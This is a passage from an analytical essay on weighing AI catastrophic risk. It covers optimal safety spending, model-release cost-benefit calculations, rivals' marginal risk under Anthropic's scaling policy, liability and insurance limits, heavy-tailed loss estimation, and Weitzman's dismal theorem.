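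That price assumes we could remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. In the main version of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade. No amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, roughly five times the share the United States spends on defense. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

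Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the draws. In a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, with the other inputs unchanged, the best level falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The results are therefore a strong argument against ignoring a risk of around 1%, but a weak guide to how much to spend. Nobody has spent close to 1% of GDP on AI safety, so there is no record of what that much spending would achieve.

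In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same method to a specific set of policies. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

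"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that a set of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the program is worth its cost even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

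Most of these choices are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the low end of the government's range for the value of a life and a high discount rate, and they count no benefit to foreigners. With the government's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The reduction in risk is the hardest number to defend. If the program lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, it would cost more than it was worth to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the coming decade, and judge that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it is only a judgment. Also, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs they itemize,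 and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The calculation supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general much better than it supports any particular AI policy.

Shulman and Thornley's main aim is to separate the case for prevention from longtermism, a movement concerned with how well humanity's distant future goes. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. A government that acted on this view would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by building sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would not tolerate such a policy for long. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would demand far less of them, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

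### The same inputs in a single release

The results in *The A.I. Dilemma* depend heavily on risk aversion because the benefits it considers are large enough to transform the economy. In the release example, the $40 billion benefit is less than 0.05% of the world's annual output. If it is spread widely, nobody becomes much richer, so the last dollar is worth nearly as much as the first, however risk-averse people are. Risk aversion still matters if the loss could wipe out most consumption, and Weitzman's dismal theorem describes the limiting case.

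The answer depends on the value placed on a life. At $5 million per life instead of $10 million, the catastrophe costs $5 trillion and both switching points double, to 0.375% and 2.5%. At $20 million, they are half what they were at $10 million. The value of a life doesn't matter if the benefits are also lives. Suppose the $40 billion represents 4,000 lives that the model would save through better medicine. General release then saves more lives than it takes, on average, when p is below 0.4%.

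Future generations matter mainly when a catastrophe could prevent them from existing, which a million deaths would not do. When extinction is possible, counting them can greatly change the balance of harms and benefits. In Jones's model of spending to reduce extinction risk, giving future people the same total weight as everyone now alive raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. The 91.2% comes from discounting the future at almost zero, which makes the value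 of any permanent improvement enormous. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

Even 50% will seem absurd to many people. One reason is that Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits.

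### Harm that rivals would cause anyway

Jones compares a world with AI to a world without it, but no single laboratory can choose between those worlds. A laboratory controls only its marginal risk, which is the risk that rivals would not cause anyway. The choice of baseline can matter as much as any of the inputs above, and at least one developer now has formal rules about that choice.

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July drops that promise. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

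The policy requires each of the company's regular risk reports to include a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally give final approval. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

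Anthropic must follow stricter rules if it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These checks are useful because the argument is convenient for Anthropic, but Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high enough to require the extra analysis.

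The release example shows how much depends on the baseline. At p = 1%, general release scores −60, an average net loss of $60 billion. If rivals would cause four fifths of the risk anyway, the laboratory's own release adds only $20 billion of expected loss, so general release scores +20. But rivals with similar models would also provide similar benefits. If they would supply four fifths of those too, the release adds only $8 billion of benefit, and the score is −12:

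| What rivals would do anyway | General release ($bn) | Restricted release ($bn) | Withholding ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −60 | 5 | 0 |
| Cause four fifths of the risk | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| Cause four fifths of the risk and supply four fifths of the benefits | −12 | 1 | 0 |

Discounting both sides equally shrinks the score from −60 to −12 but can't make it positive. The laboratory can justify general release over withholding only by showing that rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. With four fifths of the risk already present, release is better only if rivals would supply less than half of the benefits. This could be true of a model that is unusually good at medicine but only average at hacking, though it is unlikely for a model that does everything slightly better than its competitors.

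Treating rivals' harm, but not their benefits, as something that would happen anyway is especially misleading when every developer does it. Suppose five laboratories have identical models, each of which adds a fifth of the 1% risk, and any one of them would be enough to give the public the full $40 billion of benefit. Each laboratory subtracts its $20 billion of expected harm from the full benefit, calculates a gain of $20 billion, and releases its model. The calculated gains add up to $100 billion, but the five releases together produce an expected net loss of $60 billion. If each laboratory had counted only a fifth of the benefit, each would have calculated a loss of $12 billion, and the five losses would have added up to the correct total.

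The release may also affect the harm that would happen "anyway". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that competitors train models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude in AI development and learn from Anthropic's research as it spreads, and that Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. A laboratory should count any extra risk it causes in this way as its own. In the second row of the table, the general release gains $20 billion, but that gain would disappear if the release also raised the risk from rivals by 0.2 percentage points.

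The July policy limits the argument when rivals are far behind. If Anthropic has a model that could automate its AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if it can't. These commitments are sensible, but they rarely bind a company that is unsure about its competitors. Clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models is hard to get, and without it Anthropic can keep assuming that a competitor is close behind.

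In August, Anthropic said that its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a news story on the trading site Webull. The benefits it cites, as Mowshowitz summarizes them, include setting a good example, publishing information about risks, supporting modest regulation and working on its models' character. These are at least the right kind of benefits to count, since a less careful developer might not provide them, but they are very hard to value. In its February report, Anthropic said that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and sometimes reasons informally. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the case for continuing but points out that the company can't be objective about it.

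### Losses that fall on outsiders

Even a laboratory that wants to weigh harms against benefits honestly has a financial reason to undercount the harm, because bankruptcy caps its own loss and the victims bear the rest. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, the laboratory has no financial reason to prevent more. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

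A company doesn't keep all the benefits of its product either, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the laboratory in the release example earns a quarter of the benefits as profit and can pay for a tenth of the $10 trillion loss. Its switching points are then two and a half times society's, at about 0.47% and 3.1%. At p = 2%, society should withhold the model, but the laboratory gains about $2 billion on average from a restricted release. The incentive to take the risk is stronger for companies that can pay for less of the loss. A smaller laboratory that can pay for only a hundredth of it gains $8 billion on average from a general release at the same p, while society loses $160 billion on average.

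Lawsuits after a catastrophe can't solve this, because courts can't collect money a company doesn't have. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages earlier, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose there are a hundred of these near misses for every catastrophe in the release example, and the laboratory can pay $1 trillion of the $10 trillion loss. Charging it $90 billion for each near miss would, on average, recover the missing $9 trillion while the laboratory can still pay.

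Weil's proposal works only if near misses happen, are discovered and lead to successful lawsuits. Courts would also have to decide how close each accident came to a catastrophe, which requires estimating the same disputed probability. Lawmakers have done little to make such claims easier. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI systems prove their cases.

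Compulsory insurance could also make companies pay in advance. If p = 0.5%, an insurer would have to charge at least $50 billion a year to cover the whole loss from a general release, which is more than the release is worth. It could cover a restricted release for about $10 billion, leaving $15 billion of net benefit, so the premiums would lead the laboratory to the right choice. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion of capital combined.

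Governments had the same difficulty with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, which would be valuable in AI too. But $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the loss in the release example, and victims and taxpayers bear any losses above the cap.

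Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of insurers' main fears is that a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, because insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time.

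Other insurers are selling cover for AI. Munich Re has covered the failure of AI products to perform as promised since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, began to offer insurance for AI agents in 2025, linked to safety audits. These policies may well improve safety in ordinary use, but they are far too small to affect decisions about catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, which is 0.003% of $10 trillion.

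A tax would not depend on anyone's ability to pay after a disaster. Jones argues that AI laboratories impose huge costs on outsiders that the market almost certainly fails to correct, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. A tax on releases could be better targeted, because a chip tax is the same whether or not a model is dangerous. Officials would need to estimate p to set a release tax. In the release example, the right tax on a general release is $50 billion if p is 0.5%, which is enough to stop the release, but $5 billion if p is 0.05%, which is too little to stop it.

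## Checking whether the average loss means anything

The release example includes only one catastrophe, which costs $10 trillion. Real losses vary in size, and an expected-loss calculation replaces them with their average. For some kinds of harm, that average depends almost entirely on events larger than any on record.

### Power laws and caps

Many kinds of large loss roughly follow a power law, which means that a tenfold increase in the size of the loss always divides its probability by the same number. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss is larger than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the minimum loss and a is the tail index. A loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer if the index is 2, but only about three times rarer if the index is 0.5.

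If the index a is above one, the mean is a/(a − 1) times m. That gives 3m for an index of 1.5 and 11m for an index of 1.1. At one or below, the mean is infinite. With an index of exactly one, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as common as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, but ten times as large, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each larger group also adds that amount, without end. Below one, each group adds more than the one before.

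Nobody can lose an infinite amount, so an analyst can reasonably cap the loss. The mean is then finite, but at a low index it depends largely on the cap. With an index of 0.5, the mean is the square root of the product of the minimum loss and the cap. If the minimum is $1 billion, a cap of $10 trillion gives a mean of $100 billion. A cap of $80 quadrillion, or $10 million for each person alive, gives a mean of about $8.9 trillion.

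| Tail index | Mean with a $10 trillion cap | Mean with an $80 quadrillion cap | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | $3bn |
| 1.1 | $6.6bn | $9.2bn | $11bn |
| 1.0 | $9.2bn | $18bn | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $35bn | $546bn | Infinite |
| 0.5 | $100bn | $8,944bn | Infinite |

The choice of cap can reverse a release decision. Suppose that general release has a 2% chance of causing an incident that costs at least $1 billion, that restricted release has a 0.4% chance, and that the tail index is 0.5. With the lower cap, general release gains $38 billion on average and is the best option. With the higher cap, general release loses $139 billion on average and restricted release loses $11 billion, so the laboratory should withhold the model.

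Neither cap is clearly right. The higher one is roughly 700 times the world's annual output, which no one could pay, but the lower one leaves out every catastrophe that kills more than a million people. The mean also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. The figures above assume that losses beyond the cap can't happen. If the analyst instead allows them but counts each as exactly $10 trillion, the mean nearly doubles from $100 billion. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results.

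*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) defends using models with an infinite mean for losses that are obviously finite, because these models often fit the data better. It acknowledges that no dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. In practice, calling the mean infinite means that the average keeps growing across the whole range of observed losses, with no sign in the data of where it would stop.

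### Why short records look reassuring

The average of a short record of such losses is usually far below the true mean. With an index of 0.5 and the $80 quadrillion cap, the true mean is $8.9 trillion, and only about one incident in 95 is larger than that. A typical record of 20 incidents averages about $70 billion, less than a hundredth of the true mean, and roughly 95% of such records average less than the true mean. More data closes this gap slowly, since doubling the length of the record typically only about doubles its average.

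*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a country where people's heights follow a power law but have the same average as Americans' heights today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people would almost certainly conclude that people in this country were tiny.

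### How to estimate a tail

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a dataset. For most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst picks a threshold, discards the losses below it and fits this distribution to the excesses to estimate its shape parameter. For heavy tails, the tail index is one divided by the shape, so a shape above one means an index below one and an infinite mean.

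The hard part is choosing the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few losses remain. A common check is to repeat the fit at many thresholds and look for a range where the index hardly changes.

The Hill estimator, a simpler method, divides each of the largest losses by the threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the inverse of that average. According to Chen and Wang, analysts can use roughly the top 1–5% of the data. The estimator's standard error is about the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. To tell an index of 0.9 from an index of 1 with reasonable confidence, an analyst needs about 324 losses above the threshold, or some 6,500 in total if the tail is the top 5%. Hardly any catastrophic risk has a record that long. Even for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures,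 a study that Chen and Wang cite estimated an index below 1 for six of eight business lines, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

### Cyber losses, pandemics and wars

The fitted tails most relevant to AI are for cyberattacks, epidemics and wars, since a model could contribute to any of these. Most published estimates of the tail index are below one.

In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with 132,126 cyber events from a commercial database. Only 3,792, under 3%, had both a dollar loss and the company details they needed. Their Hill estimates were mostly below 0.5, whatever the type of attack or industry. Companies often avoid reporting cyber losses, so the usable events may not be typical.

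These were mostly losses at single companies, whereas a catastrophe would probably hit thousands at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, therefore used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by common cause. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims and fitted an index of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. (They report an exponent of 1.74, but it describes the density curve, whose exponent is one higher than the tail index.)

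Extrapolating from this, they expect a loss of about $200 billion roughly once every 206 years and consider that manageable for the insurance industry. That interval is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years when they resampled and refitted their data. They also measured events by number of victims, not dollars, and assumed that an event with a hundred times as many victims costs a hundred times as much. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted their data about as well.

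*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives the best-known estimate for pandemics. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people, and fitted the tail to the 25 or so that killed more than 200,000. The fitted shape parameter was 1.62, which gives a tail index of about 0.62. After capping deaths at the world's population, they estimated that epidemics in this tail kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The correction is useful, but it depends on the shape parameter, which has a standard error of 0.52. Within two standard errors, the index ranges from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the fit alone can't establish that the uncapped mean is infinite.

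Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. When he fitted a pure power law, the index rose with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to above one at the highest thresholds. Random data drawn from a log-normal distribution behaved the same way. The records are also badly incomplete. The list has only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics Corral found that each killed more than 10,000 people.

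Corral's criticism of the evidence is convincing, but the average is still unreliable. As an exercise, he estimated the final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average of past cases was 21 million, a log-normal distribution gave 109 million, and a power law with an index below one gave infinity. The two distributions fit the data equally well, so the estimate depends more on the choice between them than on the data.

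In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population and obtained an index of 0.71. Their estimate stayed almost constant over a fortyfold range of thresholds, which makes it more credible. But they left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so the result applies to a world without much of modern medicine.

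War deaths have the clearest heavy tail. Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fitted a power law to the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The index was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports similar results from three conflict databases, which convert to indices of 0.54 to 0.64.

| Harm | Source | Data | Tail index |
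|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, dollars lost | Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 losses | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Cyber, number of victims | Henderson and colleagues | More than 150 events | 0.74 |
| Epidemics, deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, about 25 in the tail | 0.62 |
| Epidemics, yearly deaths as a share of population | Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, 182 with death tolls | 0.71 |
| Wars between states, battle deaths | Clauset | 95 wars, 51 in the tail | 0.53 |

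A tail estimate is more believable if a known process could produce losses that large. The median war in Clauset's data killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to escalation. Deaths in a conflict can rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and a few such increases in a row produce an enormous war. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, which limits their size.

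An analyst of AI risk can look for similar brakes. During the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, companies not yet infected switched off their computers as word spread. A laboratory that can quickly cut off access to its model can limit some kinds of misuse, but not the spread of a pathogen that someone has already released.

### What AI incident records can add

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the news, of harm from AI systems. They can show which failures are common, which are becoming more frequent, and which affect many people through a single flaw. Information about single flaws would be especially useful if the databases consistently recorded the number of victims and the shared cause. In Henderson and colleagues' data, the four events that cost about $1 billion or more were all among the ten with the most victims, which is some evidence that the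 same process produces both small and large events.

That assumption is much harder to defend for AI as a whole. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon cause harm in such different ways that we could learn almost nothing about the second from a curve fitted to thousands of cases of the first.

The lack of a catastrophe so far also doesn't show that the tail is thin. Large wars have been less frequent since the Second World War, but Clauset found that a quiet period this long is normal even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. The pattern would have to continue for about another century from 2003 to be statistically significant evidence of a change. AI has a far shorter record. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, and an analyst who relied only on incident databases would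 have exactly this problem. Scenario estimates can cover events that have never happened, but they replace missing data with judgment.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often use other measures for extreme losses. The 99% value at risk is the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

Value at risk is finite for any tail index, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that for heavy tails it typically has a much smaller estimation error than expected shortfall. It is also less sensitive to the cap than the mean is. For a single incident with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum loss of $1 billion, raising the cap from $10 trillion to $80 quadrillion multiplies the mean by 89 but multiplies the 99% value at risk by only about 4, from $2.5 trillion to $9.8 trillion.

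This stability comes from ignoring how bad the worst cases are. In the original release example with p = 0.5%, the 99% value at risk of a general release is zero, because the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The 99.9% value at risk is $10 trillion, but it would be the same if p were 5%. A regulator who relied on either number could miss a tenfold change in the probability of catastrophe.

Value at risk can also make spreading risks look harmful, and when the index is below one, spreading them may actually be harmful. Chen and Wang describe results showing that diversifying across independent losses of this kind makes a large total loss more likely. With an index of 0.5, an insurer that covers half of each of two such risks is about 41% more likely to suffer a given very large loss than one that covers all of a single risk. This weakens the case for pooling AI catastrophes to make them insurable.

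Expected shortfall does count the worst cases, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. If losses are capped, it is even more sensitive to the cap than the mean is. In the single-incident example, raising the cap increases it from $5 trillion to $885 trillion. In the original release example, the 99% expected shortfall is 100 times the expected loss whenever p is below 1%, so it adds nothing to a comparison of expected losses. Estimating it also requires a lot of data. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that, even if losses follow a Pareto distribution with a finite mean, the number of observations limits how far into the tail anyone can reliably estimate expected shortfall.

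A small change in the fitted tail can determine whether expected shortfall is finite. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) describes two sets of losses with shape parameters of 0.82 and 1.02. Expected shortfall is finite for the first and infinite for the second, though the two shapes would be hard to tell apart reliably in most datasets. An alternative is median shortfall, the median loss beyond the value at risk. It is always finite, but at the 99% level it equals the 99.5% value at risk, so it doesn't reflect the size of the worst losses either.

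### Three tests before using the average

A laboratory can test its average by changing the inputs that matter most and seeing whether its decision changes. Suppose it has a record of 25 comparable incidents that each cost at least $1 billion, the largest costing $100 billion. The Hill estimate of the tail index is 0.7. With a cap of $80 quadrillion, the average incident costs $546 billion. If general release has a 2% chance of causing an incident and restricted release has a 0.4% chance, general release is worth $29 billion and restricted release $23 billion.

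1. **Does the answer change with the cap?** Lowering the cap to $10 trillion reduces the average to $35 billion. General release is still the best option.
2. **Does it change with the index?** With 25 incidents, the standard error is 0.14, so the true index could easily be 0.5. The average would then be $8.9 trillion, and the laboratory should withhold the model.
3. **Does it change with the largest observation?** Without the $100 billion incident, the index rises to 0.77, the average falls to about $210 billion, and general release remains best. But one additional incident of $1 trillion would lower the index to 0.61 and raise the average to $1.9 trillion, which makes restricted release the best option.

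The decision passes the first test and fails the other two, so an expected gain of $29 billion is not a good enough reason for a general release. The laboratory needs either much better evidence about the tail or a decision rule that doesn't depend on the average.

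## The dismal theorem and whether it applies to a release

Heavy tails matter even more when a decision-maker averages utility instead of money, because an extra dollar is worth most to people who have lost nearly everything. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that, under assumptions economists often use, one sure unit of future consumption can be worth an infinite amount today. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He rejected the literal reading, which implies that a society should pay almost any price for protection against catastrophe and that a laboratory should withhold any model that could conceivably cause one. His critics found several ways to remove the infinity, but their corrections leave a smaller problem that affects release decisions.

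### How the infinity arises

Suppose each person consumes one unit today and C units in the future, after subtracting the damage from any catastrophe. Let y be the natural logarithm of C. If y is 0, consumption stays the same. Each time y falls by 1, consumption shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, so zero consumption corresponds to y = −∞.

Weitzman assumes that relative risk aversion, η, is the same at every level of consumption. An extra unit is then worth C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηy). His examples use η = 2. To find what a sure extra unit in the future is worth today, we average e^(−ηy) over all possible futures. (Weitzman also multiplies by a discount factor for time, but this can't make an infinite average finite.)

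If y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is

e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

The present value of a sure future unit is finite for any s, but it rises very fast as s increases. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is about 7 units if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2, and about 66 million if s is 3.

The problem arises when s is unknown and analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior beliefs. Weitzman gives each value of s an initial weight proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge that the spread is small. After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls in proportion to s^(−(n + k)). Doubling a large s therefore divides its weight by roughly 2^(n + k), which is fixed, but multiplies the value of a sure unit by e^(6s²), which grows with s. However large n is, the value eventually grows faster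 than the weight shrinks, so the average over all values of s is infinite.

Averaging a normal distribution over an unknown s produces a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails. The table compares the two with η = 2, k = 1, a mean of 0 and ten observations whose standard deviation is 1. The last two columns multiply the value of an extra unit by the probability density of y at that point, which shows how much that level of consumption contributes to the average:

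| y | Consumption, compared with today | Value of an extra unit | Contribution, normal | Contribution, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 485 million | Practically 0 | 353 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10^17 | Practically 0 | 120 million |

Under the normal distribution, the contributions shrink so quickly that the average is only 7.4. Under the Student-t, they keep growing, so the average is infinite, even though ten observations would rarely be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

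More data moves the problem to lower levels of consumption but doesn't remove it. With 100 observations, the contributions shrink at first as consumption falls, and grow again only below a billionth of a trillionth of today's level, which for the whole world economy is far less than one cent. An infinity that comes from such levels has no practical meaning. With ten observations, the contributions never shrink, so the result is harder to dismiss.

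### The bound from the value of a life

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a lower limit on consumption, D, below which people die. He gives death a utility of zero and chooses D to match what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If the value of a statistical life is λ times a person's consumption, then

D = (1 + (η − 1)λ)^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2, this is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman takes 100 as a rough estimate of λ for an individual, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. But he thinks that λ should presumably be much higher when the loss is civilization or life on Earth, and uses 1,000 as an example. The next table applies his formulas to both values and to 10,000, with the same two distributions as before:

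| λ | Lowest consumption counted | Value of a sure unit, normal | Value of a sure unit, Student-t | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 | 22 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 70 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.4 | 380 | 98% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. Nobody knows whether λ for the end of civilization is closer to 100 or to 10,000, yet the answer determines whether people should give up a third of their consumption or nearly all of it.

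The formal theorem states that, for any fixed amount of data, the value of a sure unit rises without limit as λ rises. If λ is fixed instead, enough data brings the value to its true level, so cost-benefit analysis works normally when there is plenty of data relative to the size of λ. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is little data and λ is a guess.

### Nordhaus and Costello on the assumptions

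William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions. But he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a heavy tail is not enough by itself to produce the dismal theorem's infinite value. The probability of very low consumption must also fall more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. If the probability density near zero is proportional to C^b, where C is consumption, the value of a sure unit is infinite only if risk aversion is at least b + 1. Weitzman's assumption is especially strong because he gives a heavy tail to the logarithm of consumption, not to consumption itself.

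To see whether real tails are heavy enough for the theorem to apply, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of country-years. He fitted a tail index of about 4.2 to all falls of at least 15%, and 2.4 to falls of more than 70%. He reasoned that with an index of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

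This is less reassuring than it looks. Nordhaus's index describes the cumulative probability, which falls one power faster than the density in his condition. The required risk aversion therefore equals the index, so an index of 3 requires risk aversion of 3, not 4. For the largest falls, the index is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is hard to distinguish from Weitzman's value of 2. The most extreme observations also all come from one country, Liberia. A country whose economy collapses can still trade and receive aid, but neither would be possible if the whole world collapsed at once.

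In one of his objections to the dismal theorem, Nordhaus supposes there is a tiny chance that an asteroid will destroy the Earth, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If relative risk aversion is constant and above 1, zero consumption has infinite disutility, so people should pay the $10 trillion however small the chance, even one in 10^1,000,000. No society would do this, and Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

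In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. Weitzman wrote that by objecting to the function's extreme results, Nordhaus "is making my case for me" that conclusions depend on the choice of function. This is a fair reply to Nordhaus, given his own models, but it doesn't defend the function. The asteroid example is still a good reason to reject infinite disutility.

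Christopher Costello and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2010, showing that the theorem no longer holds if warming has an upper limit. Nordhaus cites them and uses ice-core records to suggest a limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

Weitzman replies that an upper bound on warming does not put an upper bound on harm. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he notes that in a standard climate model, 10°C of warming destroys only 19% of world output. If this happened two centuries from now, the loss would be the same as if the economy had grown by 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Economists had calibrated the model's damage formula to small temperature changes, and other formulas that fit small changes equally well imply far worse damage at 10°C.

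In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) agrees that physics may limit warming over any finite period. But he points out that the formulas used by critics such as Costello leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can reach zero at some temperature below the limit, the result is infinite again.

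### Utility with a lower limit

A utility function is bounded below if no outcome can have a utility lower than some fixed number. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, which goes to minus infinity as consumption, C, approaches zero, so it is unbounded below. With a risk aversion of 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of C, which can't fall below zero.

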